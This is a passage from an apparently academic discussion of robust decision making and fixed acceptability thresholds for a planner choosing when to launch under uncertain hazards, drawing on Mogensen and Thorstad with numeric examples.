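Counting members of a continuous range requires a way to measure its parts, and that measure can act like a probability distribution. Suppose g is 2 percent, p0 lies between 10 and 50 percent, δ lies between 0.001 and 3 percent, and an option is acceptable if it is worth at least 75. Launching now is acceptable in 37.5 percent of the combinations, those with p0 at or below 25 percent. Waiting ten years is acceptable in 18 percent of them if the planner measures hazards on a linear scale, but in 43 percent on a logarithmic scale. A planner who picks the option that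 is acceptable in more combinations would therefore launch under the first scale and wait under the second, so the choice of scale affects the decision just as a choice of prior would.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence. If the set contains probability distributions, and the evidence doesn't make any single one correct, a measure of how many distributions favour an option isn't the probability that the option is right. They admit this defence fails when the set contains possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. The background hazard has one true value, so the planner in the example can't use the defence.

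They are more positive about letting each model approve every date it finds acceptable instead of naming only the best one. Suppose 60 percent of the models favour waiting and 40 percent favour launching now. If the planner offers delays of ten and eleven years and counts only each model's favourite, the 60 percent may split evenly between the two delays, and launching now wins. If each model can approve several dates, most of those that approve one delay will also approve the other, so offering both does no harm. This is an advantage for launch timing because the possible dates can be divided as finely as anyone likes.

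Users of Robust Decision Making usually judge an option by how far it falls short of the best one available, so adding a new date can make an old one unacceptable. This can't happen with a fixed threshold, which Mogensen and Thorstad prefer, particularly for catastrophes. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if people discovered that nothing could have prevented it.

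When launch is dangerous, a fixed threshold can stop a model from influencing the choice of date. If p0 is 50 percent, the hazard is 1 percent and g is 2 percent, waiting 20 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 54 percent. No date is worth more than 54 under this model, so none meets a threshold of 75. The planner could lower the threshold to 52 so that the model affects the choice, but almost any date would then pass under more optimistic models.
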